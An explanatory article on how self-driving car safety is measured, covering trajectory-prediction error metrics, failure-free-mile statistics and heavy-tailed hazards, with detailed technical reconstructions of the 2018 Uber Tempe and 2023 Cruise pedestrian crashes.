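# Measuring How Self-Driving Cars Handle Rare Events and Unusual Movements of Road Users

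## What has to be measured, and why counting miles is not enough

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that performs the whole driving task without a human driver, as in the driverless taxis (robotaxis) that several companies now run in cities. Engineers can measure fairly quickly how an ADS handles ordinary traffic, because ordinary traffic supplies many examples. It is harder to measure how an ADS handles rare events, which are situations that occur seldom per mile driven, whether or not the training data contains examples of them. The same is true of unusual movements by road users, even those that are not especially rare. Results are also hard to compare, because a researcher may report forecasting error in metres while a regulator wants deaths per mile, and nobody has a reliable way to convert one into the other.

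A cyclist riding against traffic is a good test case. The behaviour is dangerous because motorists do not look for a bicycle coming from that direction. *Classifying Urban Locations by Cyclist Facility Usage and Directional Alignment* (He, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) cites figures showing that "wrong side of road" was the primary factor in 13.6 percent of fatal and serious-injury bicycle crashes in California in 2023.

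### From the sensors to the brakes

Say the car is travelling at 12 metres per second, about 27 miles per hour, and the cyclist is 50 metres ahead in the same lane, approaching at 5 metres per second. Cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses) record the scene many times a second. Perception, the part of the system that detects, classifies and tracks objects, has to find the bicycle in each frame and link the detections into one track with a position and a velocity. Trajectory prediction uses that track and the scene to forecast where the cyclist will be over the next few seconds. A planner then chooses a path and speed for the car, and a controller turns the plan into steering and braking. *Measuring What Matters* (Da, Isele and colleagues, 2025) describes the same chain but counts the predictor as part of perception. Some newer systems train a single network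 to turn sensor data into a driving path, so there may be no separate forecast to inspect.

The gap closes at 17 metres per second. A car that brakes at 6 metres per second squared needs two seconds and 12 metres to stop, and the cyclist covers another 10 metres in that time. Half a second of sensing and computing uses up 8.5 metres more, so the car needs 30.5 of the 50 metres if everything works. If the tracker takes one extra second to establish that the bicycle is approaching, only 2.5 metres remain. With a cyclist riding the usual way, the gap would close at 7 metres per second, so the extra second would use up only 7 metres.

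Each stage can fail in its own way, and engineers can check some stages better than others. In *Software Risk and Autonomy* (2018), a talk to a NASA workshop, the safety engineer Philip Koopman matched the stages with methods for checking them. He listed traditional software validation for control software and a "checker" for planning. The checker is a simple, separately validated program that intervenes when the car is about to leave a safe envelope. Koopman put three question marks next to the stages that rely on machine learning.

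### Metres of error

Researchers usually score a trajectory predictor by replaying recorded traffic and comparing each forecast with what the road user went on to do. Average displacement error (ADE) is the distance in metres between predicted and actual positions, averaged over the forecast. Final displacement error (FDE) is that distance at the last step. For a forecast of T steps, with ŷₜ the predicted and yₜ the actual position at step t:

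ADE = (1/T) × Σ ‖ŷₜ − yₜ‖, summed over t = 1, …, T

FDE = ‖ŷ_T − y_T‖

Suppose the cyclist advances 5, 10 and 15 metres in one, two and three seconds, and the model forecasts 4, 8 and 12 metres. The errors are 1, 2 and 3 metres, so the ADE is 2 metres and the FDE is 3. If the model instead forecasts travel in the direction of the lane, and puts the bicycle at −5, −10 and −15 metres, the errors are 10, 20 and 30 metres, so the ADE is 20 metres and the FDE is 30.

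*Vehicle Trajectory Prediction via Neural Fusion of Multiple EKF-Based Trajectory Candidates* (2026) reports an average displacement error (ADE) of 0.90 metres and a final displacement error (FDE) of 1.86 metres for Trajectron++, an established predictor, on 19,405 samples of vehicle movement from the public driving dataset nuScenes. The paper's method lowers these errors to 0.78 and 1.59 metres.

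Large but rare errors barely change an average of this kind. A predictor might have an ADE of 0.5 metres on cyclists who ride with the traffic and 20 metres on those who ride against it. If 4.6 percent of cyclists ride the wrong way, the overall ADE is about 1.40 metres, and somebody will probably notice. If one in a thousand does, the overall ADE is about 0.52 metres. A team could then improve its score more by cutting the error on ordinary forecasts by three centimetres than by fixing the dangerous ones.

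Many predictors output several candidate paths, so the scoring rule matters too. A common rule counts only the candidate closest to the path actually taken. *How vehicles change lanes after encountering crashes* (2026) instead averages over all 20 predictions, because the closest candidate can't be identified in advance on the road.

### The part and the whole car

ADE measures one component of the car, but passengers and cyclists care about how the whole car drives. Several groups have checked how well ADE predicts the whole car's performance.

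Tran, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *What Truly Matters in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving?*, ran eight predictors in a traffic simulator with two different planners and scored the resulting driving for safety, speed and comfort. Average displacement error (ADE) on a fixed dataset had no significant correlation with driving performance, but ADE measured inside the simulation, where predictions affected what happened next, correlated strongly. They attribute this to a "dynamics gap": other road users' movements are fixed in a recording, but on the road, a forecast that makes the car brake also changes what the cyclist does next, so each predictor faces somewhat different situations. They estimate that this gap accounts for 77 percent of the mismatch with one planner and 70 percent with the other.

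Computing time also affected the scores. When the simulation ran in real time, a simple rule that assumes everything keeps its current velocity took one millisecond to compute and scored 0.753. LaneGCN, a neural network that uses the lane map, took 24 milliseconds and scored 0.637. These results are limited because the simulator gave the predictors perfect perception. "Safety" also meant keeping more than a metre away from others, because one of the planners hardly ever crashed.

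Da and colleagues also found only a weak relation between ADE and driving performance across 9,059 scenarios. They argue that at a busy intersection a predictor should cover every plausible manoeuvre, even if this makes it less accurate. For example, if a forecast includes the possibility that a cyclist will swing out around a parked van, the planner can slow down in case this happens. If the cyclist then rides straight on, including that possibility increases the average error.

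*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar comparison for the path that a driving system plans for itself. It compares the path's error on recorded data (open-loop testing) with the system's score when it drives in a simulator (closed-loop testing). Of the seven systems, the one with the smallest error, 0.73, had the second-worst driving score, and the one with the best score had an error of 0.92. The rank correlation between error and score was −0.36 (p = 0.43). Seven systems are too few to rule out a real relationship, and the system with by far the largest error also drove worst, but the error is not a reliable basis for choosing between two good systems.

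Component tests are still worth running because they can help locate the fault when a whole-car test ends in a collision, but they are not enough to certify the car.

### Rare, unfamiliar, or altered on purpose

People in the field use "edge case" and "corner case" for several different things, and the confusion affects what a test can establish.

An event is rare if it happens few times per mile, whereas an input is out-of-distribution (OOD) for a model if it is unlike the data on which the model was trained. *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases* (Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann, 2025) defines the second idea formally. A new observation is a corner case if P(x, y) ≈ 0, where P is the distribution of sensor data x and labels y in the training set. Adding such examples to the training set therefore stops them from being corner cases. Schmidt et al. prefer this definition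 to lists of scenes that people find difficult. They point out that one such list counts a traffic jam as an anomaly, although the automated systems that BMW and Daimler sell operate only in traffic jams. An adversarial input differs from both rare events and OOD inputs in that somebody has altered it on purpose to make the model fail.

A situation can be any one of these without the others.

Behavior that is common where a car drives can still be unfamiliar to its software. *Unsafe Bicycling Behavior in Changsha, China* (Gao, Schwebel and colleagues, 2020) reports that 13.73 percent of 15,468 cyclists filmed at peak hours rode against traffic. At the one site in a shopping area, the figure was 24.54 percent. In Tempe, Arizona, He and colleagues found 4.6 percent among riders in bike lanes. (About half the riders on Tempe's sidewalks rode against the nearest lane of traffic, but sidewalks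 carry people both ways.) A predictor trained on data from streets where people seldom ride against traffic would encounter it every few minutes in Changsha. *Coverage Driven Metrics (Metrics Episode 5)* (Koopman, 2020) describes a test car taken to Australia that misjudged its distance from kangaroos because the software was built on the assumption that an animal's feet are on the ground.

Some events are rare but familiar. A pedestrian is unlikely to jump out from behind a parked car on any given mile, but developers know this scenario well and can stage or simulate it as often as they like. Schmidt and colleagues class it as risky but known. It is hard because there is little time to react.

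An image altered on purpose to fool a network is not necessarily OOD or rare. The 2018 NASA talk included well-known images of a car and a bus that networks no longer recognised after changes so slight that the slide had to magnify them. Such images are arguably OOD for a network that has only seen clean photographs, but some attacks may still succeed after developers add altered images to the training data. An attack is also not rare if someone leaves a misleading sticker at a busy junction, where every passing car meets it. Bogdoll, Nitsche and Zöllner's survey of natural anomalies on the road, *Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Driving*, leaves out adversarial attacks.

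Rarity, unfamiliarity and adversarial attacks call for different evidence. Measuring how often an event happens requires miles of driving or a roadside camera. Measuring how familiar it is to the system requires comparing it with the training set. Random sampling is of little use for testing against an adversary, because an attacker searches for the worst input and the tester has to do the same.

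The wrong-way cyclist also shows why unfamiliarity can be hard to detect. Bogdoll and colleagues rank anomalies by level, from single pixels through objects and scenes to whole scenarios, with each level harder to detect than the one before. A still image of this cyclist shows an ordinary bicycle, person and road, because much of what makes the cyclist unusual is the movement.

In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman would call anything under-represented in the training data an edge case, however common it is in the world. This is sound advice, because a company then can't excuse a failure as a freak event. But Koopman also says that any mistake without an equipment defect is by definition an edge case, and a term that broad can't help predict where the mistakes will be.

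### What failure-free miles show

The obvious way around all this is to drive the car and count. Suppose it goes through N independent trials, each with the same unknown probability p of failure, and never fails. The probability of such a clean record is (1 − p)^N. The 95 percent upper bound on p is the value at which a clean record would still have a 5 percent chance:

(1 − p)^N = 0.05

N × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.0

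For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/N, which is called the rule of three. After a hundred trials without a failure, the failure rate could still be about 3 percent, and after a thousand, about 0.3 percent.

Kalra and Paddock applied this reasoning to whole vehicles in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND, treating each mile as a trial. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95 percent confidence that its death rate is no higher, a fleet would have to drive 3 / 0.0000000109, or about 275 million miles, without a death. That would take a hundred cars twelve and a half years, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. Any real fleet will have some deaths, and estimating a rate of that size to within 20 percent would require observing about 96 of them. This would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years of driving by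 the same hundred cars.

Google's test fleet had driven 1.3 million miles by 2015. Waymo, the company that grew out of that project, has since driven more than 100 million miles without a human driver, so the estimate is partly out of date. It always applied mainly to deaths. Reported injuries were more frequent, at 77 per 100 million miles, so the rule requires only about 4 million miles without one.

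The calculation assumes independent trials of the same system in the same conditions. Koopman (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a mailing list of safety engineers, objects that any software update or change in the surroundings may invalidate the miles driven before it. The human baseline is also uncertain, and companies have an incentive to choose one that makes their cars look good. Koopman, Kane and Black (2019), in *Credible Autonomy Safety Argumentation*, add that cars in a fleet share identical software defects and often meet the same unusual conditions at once, such as Halloween costumes or a blizzard. A hundred cars passing the same parade provide far fewer than a hundred independent trials, so the true bound is looser than 3/N.

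Suppose a self-driving car meets a cyclist riding head-on toward it in its lane once per million miles (an invented figure). A fleet that drives 100 million miles will have about 100 such encounters. Even if it handles every one, by the rule of three its failure rate could still be as high as about 3 percent per encounter. If every failure killed the cyclist, this one situation could cause up to 3 deaths per 100 million miles, nearly three times the rate for human drivers from all causes combined.

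A test track or a simulator can stage the encounter 10,000 times. If the staged cyclists behave like real ones, 10,000 clean runs lower the bound to 0.03 percent. The number of runs needed to estimate a crash rate in simulation depends on how the tester chooses the runs.

### Many hazards, each very rare

Staging an encounter works only for hazards that somebody has thought of. Koopman illustrated this problem in 2018 with two imaginary cases. In both, the car meets an unsafe surprise once per million miles, and the developers drive a billion test miles and fix whatever they find.

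In two hypothetical cases, a test fleet drives 1 billion miles and meets a surprise about once per million miles. In the first, there are 100 kinds of surprise, each occurring once per 100 million miles. The fleet meets each kind about ten times, and with luck the developers fix them all. In the second, there are 100,000 kinds, each occurring once per 100 billion miles. The fleet again meets about a thousand surprises, but almost all of them are different, so fixing them removes only about one percent of the kinds. The average distance between surprises then rises from 1 million miles to 1.01 million.

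According to the heavy-tail argument, hazards that are each too rare to matter can together make up most of the risk, and finding and fixing them one at a time then barely reduces it. Total risk per mile is a sum over kinds of situation, where each term is the product of how often the situation occurs, how likely the car is to fail in it, and how much harm a failure causes. The tail is heavy when a large part of that sum comes from an enormous number of tiny terms.

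The example does not show how far this describes real roads, which is an empirical question. Koopman's own slide is headed "Heavy Tail Distribution(?)". The test log would give some indication, because a thousand incidents that are all different suggest a longer list of hazards than a thousand that keep repeating. In a 2020 post, Koopman therefore proposes tracking how often new surprises turn up, and warns that a long period without one does not mean that none are left.

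The argument also assumes that each kind of surprise needs its own fix, and this is the main point of disagreement. Ed Olson, the chief executive of the robotaxi developer May Mobility, agrees that collecting cases is hopeless. But he told Tech Brew (2026) that a sixteen-year-old who has just finished driving lessons handles unseen situations by reasoning about them, and that a car which understood human behaviour would need far less data. In the sum, such a car would have a lower chance of failure in thousands of situations at once, including ones that no engineer has listed. For example, a model that has learned that things can come from the wrong direction may need no separate training for bicycles, scooters and wheelchairs. Olson has a commercial interest in selling such cars, and the interview offers no measurements.

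Koopman accepts part of this. *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), which summarises his position paper, says that generalising from observed cases to whole classes of unusual situations will help, but that the car also needs a way to detect when it is facing a surprise. According to his later essay, robotaxi companies currently address that need by employing remote human assistants. The assistants can help only if the car calls them in time, and Koopman notes that machine-learning systems tend to be over-confident in situations they were not trained for.

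The total rate of surprises can be measured even when the tail is heavy. In both of Koopman's cases, a fleet that drives a billion miles before any repairs will encounter about a thousand surprises, and the rate is known equally well. That rate applies to the places and conditions in which the fleet drove, which engineers call its operational design domain (ODD). A new city has its own surprises, and if there are many different kinds, the earlier miles give little idea of what they are.

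## The 2018 Tempe crash: a pedestrian pushing a bicycle

An ADS can also fail in a situation that its developers know well. On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona, where there was no crosswalk. Uber's test cars had driven that route about 50,000 times, and their operators told investigators that they routinely met pedestrians crossing mid-block.

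The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car was in the right-hand lane at 44 mph when its radar first detected Herzberg, about 107 metres ahead and to the left. The system's own records show what happened next:

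| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (radar) | None |
| 5.2 | Other (lidar) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
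| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the system planned to steer around the object on its right. At 1.2 seconds, that was no longer possible, and the system registered an emergency for the first time. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. The system had reported no sensor faults and had tracked something at her position throughout.

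### How a new label became a wrong forecast

Uber's software predicted an object's path from its past positions and from a "goal", which depended mostly on the object's label. For example, the goal of a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane was usually to continue along the lane. Objects labelled "other" had no goal. The software treated them as stationary and ignored them unless they were already in the car's way.

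Whenever the label changed, the software discarded the object's past positions and treated it as new. This was the most damaging rule, because the software needed a sequence of positions to tell that Herzberg was walking across the road. By 2.6 seconds before impact, the system had been detecting her for three seconds, long enough to establish that she was moving towards the car's lane. It then relabelled her as a bicycle and predicted that she would stay where she was. A tenth of a second later, it predicted that she would travel up the left lane.

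The system also assigned no goal to pedestrians away from crosswalks. According to the final report, it could classify people there as pedestrians, though it never classified Herzberg as one. It might also predict that such a pedestrian would cross, but only from their observed velocity and only while it kept classifying them as a pedestrian. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*, written before the final report, stated instead that the system could not classify anyone as a pedestrian except near a crosswalk.

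A consistent but wrong label might not have saved her. If the system had classified her as a bicycle from the start, it would have kept her past positions but also predicted that she would turn and ride along the lane. The NTSB's account does not establish which effect would have mattered more.

### The last moment for a stop

The software limited its own braking to 7 metres per second squared (m/s²). It also limited jerk, the rate at which braking builds up, to 5 metres per second cubed (m/s³), so it needed 7/5 = 1.4 seconds to reach full braking. From 44.6 mph, or 19.94 metres per second, the stopping distance is:

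Distance while braking builds up: 19.94 × 1.4 − (5 × 1.4³)/6 ≈ 25.6 m

Speed at the end of that time: 19.94 − (5 × 1.4²)/2 ≈ 15.0 m/s

Distance at full braking: 15.04²/(2 × 7) ≈ 16.2 m

The total is about 42 metres, which the car covers in 2.1 seconds at its original speed. The system therefore had to make a correct forecast at least 2.1 seconds before impact for the car to stop in time. It detected Herzberg 3.5 seconds before that deadline but recognised the danger 0.9 seconds after the deadline. Without the jerk limit, the car could have stopped in 28 metres, and the deadline would have been 1.4 seconds before impact.

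Missing the deadline also delayed braking. If braking within both limits could not prevent a collision, the software classed the situation as an emergency and suppressed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because it was worried about false alarms. During that second, the system could check the hazard or look for another path, and the operator could take over, although no alert sounded. If braking within the limits still could not prevent a collision after the delay, the system sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually, rather than braking hard to reduce the force of the impact.

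Based on the recorded speeds, the car was about 22 metres from Herzberg when suppression began. If it had started braking then, within the automated system's braking limits, it would still have hit her at roughly 35 mph. The car was capable of much harder braking. Police tests found that it could decelerate at an average of 0.92 g, or 9 m/s², on that road. At that rate, it needed 21 metres to stop from 43 mph. With a delay of 0.2 seconds before the brakes took hold, it would have hit her at about 14 mph.

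### What a detection score would have missed

Researchers commonly score a detector by its average precision, which combines the share of real objects it finds with the share of its detections that are correct. The score treats every video frame as a separate picture. Mao, Yang and Dally (2019) point out in *A Delay Metric for Video Object Detection* that a detector that finds an object only in the second half of its frames therefore scores the same as one that finds it in every other frame. When they suppressed the first five detections of each object, mean average precision fell only from 0.64 to 0.63, while their own measure, average delay, rose from 9.0 to 13.8 frames.

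The Tempe system detected Herzberg early and kept detecting her, so it would have scored highly on a measure that ignored labels. It would have scored lower on a measure that checked labels, because it never identified her as a pedestrian. But that measure would have penalised a steady label of "bicycle" about as heavily as a label that kept switching between "bicycle" and "vehicle", although only the switching made the system discard her past positions.

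One remedy is to test whether labels are stable over time. *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles* (Hekmatnejad, Hoxha and colleagues, 2022) cites the Tempe crash and proposes a rule that a program can check on recorded data. A new object must receive a label within one second and keep it until the object disappears. A looser version requires the correct label in at least four frames out of five. The Tempe record breaks the strict rule 4.2 seconds before impact, when the object's label changed from "other" to "vehicle". Uber could have run such a check on its earlier drives, and frequent label changes would have pointed to the problem before anyone was hurt.

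The check needs a reliable way to tell that two detections belong to the same object. Uber's software treated a relabelled object as new, so a check that relied on the software's own object identities would have found a series of short-lived objects, each with a stable label. The traffic-sign study *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) defines a "flip rate", the share of consecutive observations in which the label of one physical sign changes, but leaves out tracks with fewer than five observations. If each label change ended a track, leaving out short tracks could hide the label changes that the flip rate is meant to measure. Human annotators, or a separate tracker that ignores labels, would have to supply the identities. Flip rate also has to be paired with a measure of accuracy, because an object that always gets the same wrong label has a flip rate of zero.

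Estimates of position and size can be unstable too. In *Towards Stable 3D Object Detection*, Wang, Meng and colleagues (2024) measured how much a detector's confidence and its estimates of an object's position, size and heading fluctuate between frames. They found no evident correlation between this stability and the usual accuracy scores. But their index omits class labels, so it would not have caught the changes in classification in Tempe.

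The second useful measure is prediction error just after a track breaks. Standard tests of trajectory predictors supply a complete and correct history for every road user, so they would have missed Uber's fault as well. *HiMAP* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested QCNet, a strong published predictor that outputs six candidate paths, with and without the identities that link detections into tracks. With full histories, the best of the six paths ended 1.29 metres from the true position on average. Without the identities, the error was 3.23 metres, and the share of cases in which even the best path missed by more than 2 metres rose from 16 to 52 percent.

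Much of that loss is avoidable. After Xu and colleagues retrained part of QCNet with some histories hidden, its error fell to 1.49 metres. Their method, which reconstructs an object's history from past detections without using identities, had an error of 1.33 metres. The original QCNet needed 1.3 to 1.4 seconds of unbroken track to become more accurate than that method. In Tempe, Uber's system changed the pedestrian's label several times in the 1.1 seconds between 3.8 and 2.7 seconds before impact. Uber's predictor was a different system, so these figures don't measure its errors, but the same kind of test would have revealed them.

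The size of a forecast error can mislead. If Herzberg walked at 1.5 metres per second, the forecast made 2.6 seconds before impact, which had her standing still, would have been wrong by 3.9 metres at the moment of the collision. That is not a large final displacement error, but the lanes were 4.1 metres wide, so it was enough to put her predicted position in the next lane instead of in front of the car.

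The most direct measure would be the time from first detection to a correct predicted path, compared with the time left for braking. In Tempe, the system detected the pedestrian promptly and had 3.5 seconds available, but it took 4.4 seconds to recognise that she was in the car's path. According to the NTSB, it never predicted her path correctly. Testers would need to report this time for each encounter because, as with ADE, an average would hide the rare failures. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024) describes a similar problem in the 2023 Cruise crash, where the car's tracking of a pedestrian became intermittent in the last two seconds before impact.

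### Uber's changes and the re-simulation

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash and resumed that December, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph. By then its software kept an object's past positions when it reclassified the object, and could assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing in the middle of a block. Uber had also removed the one-second suppression, allowed hard braking to soften an unavoidable collision, and raised the jerk limit to 20 m/s³. If the 7 m/s² braking limit stayed in place, the higher jerk limit alone would let a car travelling at 44.6 mph stop in 32 metres instead of 42.

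Uber also began leaving Volvo's factory-fitted collision warning and automatic emergency braking on during automated driving. It had previously disabled them because its radars and Volvo's could interfere with each other and the brakes could not prioritize competing commands.

At the NTSB's request, Uber assessed how the changes would have affected the Tempe crash by running a September 2018 version of the software on the crash's sensor data, according to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*. Uber reported that this version identified Herzberg as a pedestrian 88 metres away, 4.5 seconds before the original impact, predicted that she would cross, and began braking more than 4 seconds before impact.

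The replay is good evidence that the sensors had recorded enough information to avoid the crash. A replay is accurate only until the simulated car brakes, because after that the recording no longer matches what the car would have sensed. The simulated car braked with almost 80 metres left, far more than it needed, so we can be fairly confident that it would have stopped in time. The replay can't show which change made the difference, because the new version included changes besides those the NTSB lists.

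Passing this one test also shows very little about how the software would handle the next pedestrian. By the calculation used for failure-free miles, one success in one trial gives an upper bound of 95 percent on the failure rate, at 95 percent confidence. Even that bound is too favorable, because the engineers knew the test case before they finished the software. A program that braked for every shadow would also have passed, so a report of the result must include a count of false alarms. Uber reported no increase in false alarms, but only at speeds up to 25 mph.

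Volvo simulated its own emergency braking with 20 variations of Herzberg's walking speed and angle. The car avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. In the 17, the car did not have to stop completely, because slowing down gave her time to walk clear. Volvo assumed that the sensors worked ideally, which is a large assumption for this crash. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, drove the same model of Volvo at a moving dummy with a bicycle. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed down considerably before hitting it.

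### The operator and the company

The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system, rather than the software, as the probable cause, and said her phone had distracted her. She was streaming a television show and looked down towards the centre console for 34 percent of the time the car was moving. Her last glance down began about 6 seconds before impact and lasted 5 seconds. She started to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg.

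The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had between 2 and 4 seconds to see Herzberg and react. This estimate is cautious because it reserves the 2.1 seconds the car needs to stop under full braking, even though the car would cover the same distance, about 21 metres, in 1.1 seconds at its speed before braking.

The NTSB traced much of the operator's behaviour to the company. People are poor at watching for failures in a machine that seldom fails, and Uber did little to counter this. In autumn 2017 it cut the crew of each car from two people to one. It filmed the operators but rarely reviewed the video, although its checks between April 2017 and February 2018 caught 18 operators breaking the phone rules. It had no safety division and no formal safety plan. The agency listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and ineffective oversight as contributing factors, and attributed both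 to a poor safety culture. The NTSB also cited Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

Robert Sumwalt, then the NTSB's chairman, called the actions of both the system and the operator "symptoms of a deeper problem", according to IndustryWeek's *Uber Self-Driving Car Unit’s Safety Culture Slammed by NTSB* (2019). Uber's treatment of people crossing mid-block supports his view. The company trained its operators to expect such pedestrians, but tested software that assigned them no goal, with its emergency braking restricted and a single unsupervised person as the main safeguard.

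In 2020, Uber announced the sale of its self-driving unit to the start-up Aurora. According to BusinessLIVE's *Backup driver in Uber self-driving crash pleads guilty* (2023), the operator, originally charged with negligent homicide, pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation.

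## The 2023 Cruise crash: a pedestrian thrown into the car's path

On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the next lane, in front of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi struck her, stopped, and then drove about 20 feet (6 metres) with her underneath. She survived with severe injuries. The robotaxi had tracked her correctly until the human driver hit her, whereas the software in the Tempe crash never correctly predicted where the pedestrian was walking.

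Most of the public evidence comes from two reports that Cruise commissioned and filed with California's Public Utilities Commission (Cruise, 2024). The law firm Quinn Emanuel examined what the company had told regulators, and the engineering consultancy Exponent analysed the technical causes. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (Stanford CIS, 2024) cautions that Exponent has a reputation for working with defendants and that its analysis is heavily redacted. Koopman's *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* merges the timings from both reports into one sequence and draws less favourable conclusions from them.

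### The sequence

The robotaxi was waiting at a red light in the right-hand lane, with a Nissan on its left. After the light turned green, the pedestrian stepped into the crosswalk on the far side of the intersection against a "Do Not Walk" signal. Times in the table are measured from the moment the robotaxi hit her.

| Seconds | Event | Robotaxi's speed (mph) |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | Pedestrian enters the crosswalk and starts across the robotaxi's lane | 5.5 |
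| −5.3 | She leaves the robotaxi's lane and enters the Nissan's | 13.5 |
| −4.8 | The ADS's predicted paths for her and the Nissan become consistent with a collision | – |
| −4.7 | She stops in the Nissan's lane | 15.0 |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph without braking | 17.6 |
| −2.0 | The ADS drops her track | 17.6 |
| −0.78 | She lands in the robotaxi's lane | 18.4 |
| −0.25 | The ADS commands braking and steering | 19.1 |
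| 0 | The robotaxi's front bumper hits her | 18.6 |
| 0.23 | Its left front wheel runs over her | – |
| 1.78 | It stops | 0 |
| 1.83 | It moves off to pull over, dragging her | up to 7.7 |
| 5.8 | The ADS registers a wheel problem and begins to stop | – |
| 8.8 | Final stop | 0 |

Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the crash. Koopman therefore points to "functional insufficiencies", the engineering term for shortcomings in a design that works as intended but is inadequate for the situation.

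### Why the car moved again

The ADS had tracked the pedestrian for 35 seconds when the Nissan hit her. Within another second, as she tumbled over the Nissan's hood and roof, the ADS was classifying and tracking her only intermittently. The robotaxi eventually braked because it detected something in the road ahead, though it had no reliable track of a person there. Koopman argues that someone who has just been hit a few feet away is probably still close by, so the software should not have lost track of her.

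The software next misidentified the point of impact. Cruise's software used the location of a collision to determine what the car should do afterwards, and it based that location on the object tracks just before contact. By then the pedestrian was so close to the car, and so low, that the lidars could detect only her raised leg, which was bent out towards the next lane. The resulting track put her beside the car, so the software registered a side impact and directed the car to pull over in the outermost lane. If it had registered a frontal impact, the car would have made an emergency stop and stayed where it was.

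The software chose its response to the collision based on her position, and her intermittent label made no difference. According to Exponent, the software treated every object other than a vehicle as a pedestrian at this stage.

The car was already in the outermost lane, so it should have stayed stationary even with the wrong response. But its map mislabelled the edge of that lane, and the ADS did not classify the spot as an acceptable place to stop. Carrier Management (2024) summarised this as an error about the car's location, although Exponent attributes it to the map. Exponent calls the side-impact error the root cause and the map error a contributing factor, and says that correcting either one should have kept the car still.

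The ADS also failed to recognise that the car was dragging someone. A camera on the left side showed her feet and lower legs the whole time, and the ADS briefly detected the legs but neither classified nor tracked them. The car stopped only because one rear wheel was turning at a different speed from the others, which the ADS treated as a malfunction. Otherwise, it might have continued for up to 100 feet. Cruise's remote assistants connected within five seconds of the impact, but the car had paused for only a twentieth of a second before moving off.

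Exponent accepts that an alert human driver would have noticed the impact and would not have driven on without investigating. The dispute is about whether the robotaxi should have avoided hitting her in the first place.

### Could a careful driver have avoided the first impact?

Exponent concluded that the collision "may not have been avoidable" even if the ADS had reacted when the Nissan hit the pedestrian, and that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too. But it did not find the crash unpredictable, and it listed the car's failure to anticipate that she might re-enter its lane as a contributing factor.

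The quicker human drivers in the range Exponent assumed could have stopped before hitting the pedestrian, provided they saw the Nissan hit her. Exponent assumed that drivers take 2 to 3 seconds to react to an unexpected hazard at night, then brake for 1.1 to 1.2 seconds. The recorded speeds put the robotaxi about 23 metres from where it later hit her when the Nissan struck her. A driver who reacted in 2 seconds would have covered 16 metres before braking and less than 5 metres while braking, stopping with 2 or 3 metres to spare. A driver who took 2.5 seconds would have hit her, though at a lower speed. Comparing the total of at least 3.1 seconds with the 2.9 seconds between the two collisions makes stopping look harder than it was, because a braking car takes longer to cover the same distance. Exponent notes that glare or the windscreen pillar might have hidden the first collision.

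An ADS had more time. Exponent calculated that the robotaxi could have avoided her completely if it had requested braking 0.78 seconds before it hit her. That was 2.1 seconds after the Nissan hit her, which is hard to reconcile with the conclusion that reacting to the Nissan's collision might not have helped. Koopman uses the same figure to argue that the car could have stopped after she landed in its lane, but it would have had to react instantly, because she landed 0.78 seconds before it hit her.

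*Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (Koopman, 2024) concludes that the robotaxi had several possible ways to avoid hitting the pedestrian. The argument is stronger for the seconds before the Nissan hit her. The robotaxi more than doubled its speed while she was crossing its lane, because it predicted that she would be out of the way by the time it arrived. It then predicted that she and the Nissan might collide, but its planner checked only whether either would get in the robotaxi's way.

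One of them required very little caution. If the robotaxi had held its speed at 13.5 mph once she left its lane, and nothing else had changed, it would have been about 13 metres from the point of impact when she landed, instead of 6.6. Even with the same half-second delay before braking, it would have stopped about 5 metres short of her. It could have done this without predicting that the Nissan would throw her to the right.

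It is less clear whether a careful driver would have held back. In Axios' *Driverless cars may need to drive more like humans* (2023), Koopman said that a reasonable driver slows down on seeing something really bad happen on the road. Jennifer Dukarski, a lawyer who specialises in automated vehicles, replied in effect that nobody programs a car to expect "a human projectile coming from the other way". Koopman also cites a California law that requires drivers approaching a pedestrian in a crosswalk to slow down. But the law allows "any other action" necessary to protect the pedestrian, and the robotaxi moved slightly to the right in its lane. It also had a green light and an empty lane ahead.

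The distances support Koopman's claim that slowing would have worked. They don't show how many careful drivers would have slowed, and Exponent says only that some drivers would have reacted to the Nissan's collision and others would not. A driving-simulator study could measure how many would slow.

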